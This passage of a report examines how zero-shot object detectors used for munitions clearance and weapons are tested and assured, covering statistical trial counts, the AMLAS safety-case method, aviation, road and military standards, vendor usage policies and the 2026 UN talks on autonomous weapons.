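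Suppose testers record 100 videos of 300 frames each and see no failures in any of the 30,000 frames:

| Correlation within a video | Effective trials | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 971 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 199 | 1.5% |
| 1 (identical results) | 100 | 3% |

Even a weak correlation makes the bound about 30 times worse. With no failures in the data, testers also can't estimate the correlation, so the cautious choice is to count each video as one trial. If all 100 videos come from one site, the same argument applies to sites, and the test provides a lot of evidence about that site but very little about any other.

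Simulation can supply the missing test scenes at low cost, but a million scenes that use the same tank model and the same method of rendering rain will share any errors in that model and method.

### Holding out whole sites and whole classes

Developers usually set some images aside for testing. If they pick frames at random, neighbouring frames of one video end up on both sides of the split, and a threshold tuned on frame 100 will work on frame 101. To measure performance in a new place, they have to set aside every image from certain sites before tuning anything. In the landmine study described earlier, all 35 detectors did worse in the United States than in Italy, and a random split of the Italian images would not have shown this.

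The same rule applies to classes. A class counts as new only if nobody used it to choose the prompts, the threshold or the list of negative words. Testers can keep the names of the held-out classes secret until the day of the test, then ask ordinary operators to write the descriptions. The operators should have only the information they would have in the field, and should finish each description before seeing any results. If the developer's engineers write the descriptions and refine them against the test images, the score reflects the engineers' tuning rather than the results operators would get in the field.

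Testers can avoid objects that a web-trained model saw in its general training by choosing ones newer than the training data or by building mock-ups of vehicles that have never existed.

A good test also separately scores each combination of known or new classes with known or new sites. If the system fails only on new classes at new sites, the buyer learns that it can handle either kind of novelty on its own.

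### Testing the procedure for adding classes

Testers cannot cover every class a user might type, so they can instead test the procedure for adding classes, treating each class as one trial. They draw classes at random from the range users are likely to need, put each one through the normal procedure, and record whether the result meets a minimum standard.

To be 95% confident that at least 95% of new classes will meet the standard, a buyer needs 59 test classes to pass without a failure, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If the target is 90% of new classes, 29 are enough. Each class also needs enough images, from enough sites, to show whether it passes.

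The Eglin trial had six classes. If the standard were an arbitrary F1 of 0.6, four of the six would pass. The 95% interval for the share of all such classes that would pass runs from about 22% to 96%, which is too wide to be much use. The 410 objects provide a fair amount of evidence about those six munitions but very little about a seventh.

Testing the procedure seems to be the only one of these replies that addresses what zero-shot systems are meant to do. But it depends on future classes resembling the sampled ones, and an unfamiliar vehicle is unlikely to be a random draw from the vehicles testers had. An average over classes also doesn't guarantee performance on any particular class. An operator who types a new description knows only that most descriptions work, so the check on empty footage is still worthwhile.

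### A safety argument for one use

An assurance case sets out the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published a widely used method for machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. It has six stages:

1. Define the component's role and the conditions in which it will work.
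2. Turn the safety needs of the whole system into measurable requirements for the model.
3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Show that the developers chose and trained the model suitably.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once it is part of the full system.

Take a modest use, based on the Draper trial. A drone photographs a damaged airfield, and software marks possible munitions of six known types. A clearance team uses the marks to decide where to look first, but still searches the whole surface. The main claim is that the marks do not make the work more dangerous than it would be without them. The table shows the smaller claims that this rests on:

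| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks at least 95% of munitions on a bare runway | About 393 of 410 marked at Eglin, on one reading of the published table | Nearly supported |
| It does so on a damaged runway with rubble and litter | None | **No evidence** |
| The training data suit the task | OpenAI has not released the data behind CLIP, whose text encoder the detector uses | **Cannot be shown** |
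| The deployed version is the tested version | The team can compare the files and settings | Easy to show |
| The software warns users when conditions are unsuitable | None | **No evidence** |
| Users can add a seventh type safely | In Draper's later study, sensible additions often made detection worse | **Evidence against** |
| The team searches unmarked ground as carefully as before | Experiments with other tasks suggest that people overlook what an aid does not mark | **Evidence against** |

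The first claim is only "nearly" supported because 17 misses in 410 give an upper bound of about 6%, slightly more than the 5% the claim allows. The organisers probably reused the same munitions in different layouts, which would make the true bound higher.

Zero-shot models fit AMLAS worst on the third claim. Developers using the method are supposed to explain why they chose their training data, but a developer who downloads a web-trained model did not choose the data and often can't inspect it. The safety case then has to rely much more on verification, the fifth stage, which is why the number of independent trials matters so much.

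The last claim is mainly about how people use the software. If the marks make people less careful elsewhere, a better detector could make things worse, since they would have more reason to trust it. The developer would have to test this with real clearance teams by comparing how many unmarked munitions they find with and without the aid. As it stands, the case supports a supervised experiment on bare runways, with the six known types and no user-defined classes.

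### What aviation and road standards expect

Aviation regulators have written the most detailed expectations. The second issue of the *EASA Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), from the European aviation safety agency, asks applicants to define the operational design domain and show that their data cover it completely and represent it fairly. It deals with models that stop learning before approval.

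A zero-shot detector is technically still frozen when a user types in a new class, because its weights don't change. But the set of things it reports does change, and an approval that covers only the weights would miss this change, which matters most to the user. An applicant could close this gap by treating the word list as part of the approved design, but that would bring back a fixed list of classes. The requirement for representative training data is harder to meet, because nobody can show that billions of web images represent, for example, approaches to a particular kind of runway in haze.

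For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards caused by inadequate design rather than by a fault, as when a camera system misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI, including how to manage datasets. It is also better suited to a company that collects and labels its own driving data than to one that downloads a model.

Ünal and colleagues note that Germany and many other markets require an automated car to stay within its operational design domain. In unsuitable conditions, the car should either not start automated driving or quickly bring itself to a safe state. They see zero-shot models as a way to keep up when regulators or engineers add new conditions, because the model doesn't need retraining. Each new condition still needs testing, however. If a regulator adds "flooded road", a developer can add the words to a prompt in a minute, but would still need hundreds of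 examples of flooded roads to find out whether the monitor recognises them.

### What the developers of the models allow

Developers sometimes warn users that general test scores don't carry over to new classes. OpenAI's model card for CLIP (2021) treats every deployed use as out of scope, partly because accuracy varies with the set of classes, so each task needs its own test. It treats surveillance as always out of scope, however well the model performs. But the card has no legal force, and OpenAI released CLIP's code under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict what the code is used for. The Apache licence for Grounding DINO and the GNU licence for YOLO-World don't rule out military use either.

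Some companies attach conditions to the use of their models. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama 4 bars military uses, although Meta has allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models since November 2024. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit using its services to develop, buy or use weapons.

Governments can negotiate their own terms with model vendors, but vendors can refuse. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a US Defense Department demand to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Openly licensed models are easier to use for a developer who needs a frozen version and the freedom to test it, but no one takes responsibility if they fail.

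### What military rules require when the targets change

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the system realistically and test it again after changes to confirm that the safety features still work. Most weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding.

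The directive addresses changes of target more directly than the other rules. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or intended targets differ substantially from those of the approved version. This works well when an engineering team spends months adding a target, but less well when an operator can add one by typing. Somebody has to decide whether "armoured vehicle" differs substantially from "tank", while the software accepts either term immediately. A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator does not need senior approval, but it must still meet the testing requirements.

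A US manual from December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It treats testing as continuing after fielding, because both the software and the conditions can change. But in May 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational tests to shrink to 46 staff, which may reduce the capacity for this testing.

The UK's *JSP 936* (2024) applies to AI throughout the armed forces, from office software to weapons. Under it, named people are responsible for a system's risks, and project teams are expected to manage those risks for as long as the system is in use. Because *JSP 936* is so broad, the team has to judge whether a new target class is a routine use of the system or a change that needs a new assessment.

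Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty binds the UK. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

Article 36 does not mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons, includes weapons modified after passing a review. On that reading, a new target class could require a new review if it changes what the weapon does. A legal reviewer can't approve every sentence an operator might type, so approval would probably be limited to certain classes and surroundings.

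| Rule | What happens when the target classes change |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Renewed testing, and a new senior review if an autonomous weapon's intended targets differ substantially |
| US manual on operational testing | Testing continues after fielding |
| UK JSP 936 | The project team continues to manage the risks and judges whether to reassess them |
| Article 36 | Not mentioned, but the ICRC's guide calls for a new review of modified weapons |

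Each of these relies on an organisation having time to review a change of targets. A zero-shot interface removes the step when that review would happen. A developer could restore the step by having the software accept a new class only after a second, authorised person has recorded a test result for it.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2024, a group of government experts has drafted elements of a possible agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), came close to covering zero-shot recognition by advising states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The draft also called for limits on the types of target, realistic testing, and measures against automation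 bias and biased datasets.

Most of the draft's section on reviews and testing was advice, since it used the word "should". In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, objected that weapons reviews are already a legal duty under Article 36 and asked for the section to become the basis of binding rules.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus at the end of their session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it a week later. According to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that the report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that humanitarian law applies, and requires control and human judgment. It also lists ways to reduce risks and measures on accountability. The report creates no legal obligations.

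In a second United Nations transcript, recorded shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that if the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, they have determined the targets themselves. If they specify only a class and the system decides which objects belong to it, the system still counts as autonomous. The definition would therefore cover a zero-shot weapon told to look for "tank" and left to attack whatever matches, however carefully the description was worded. The definition also depends on a system's capabilities, so a developer can't avoid it by stating a different purpose.

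The final text is weaker on testing and modifications. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that it lost its references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation attributes the weakening to states including Russia and the United States. In the United Nations transcript, France listed reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing among the missing elements. The United States also said that the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Governments therefore considered, but did not settle, what should happen when a weapon's targets change.

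Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to keep a paragraph under which only a human could change a weapon's target and mission parameters. That rule would stop a system from changing its own targets, but it would not restrict a human operator who types in a new target class.

The ICRC (2026) proposed stricter limits before the session. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the rest to objects that are military "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a civilian lorry becomes a lawful target only through its use, for example if it carries ammunition. That restriction suits a recogniser's abilities, because a camera may show that an object is a tank but seldom shows what a lorry is carrying.

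At the preparatory meeting, Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama called for negotiations on a new agreement. France said it could support negotiations but would work with others on a mandate acceptable to everyone. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising the technology. The United States wanted more detailed legal and technical work, possibly in subgroups. China and the UK welcomed the report and hoped for a new mandate with broad support. Before the adoption, Turkey had said that the group's work should not lead to a binding treaty and that Turkey would carry out weapons reviews only as its existing obligations require.

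Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiations by September. They included 70 parties to the convention, a majority, but the consensus rule lets a single party block a decision. Before the review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposal failed and that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

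Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts now have two years to develop the text and recommend whether it should be binding. France and the United States have said that the review of modified systems needs further work, so the experts may return to it. Until they agree, each state decides whether typing in a new target class requires a review.
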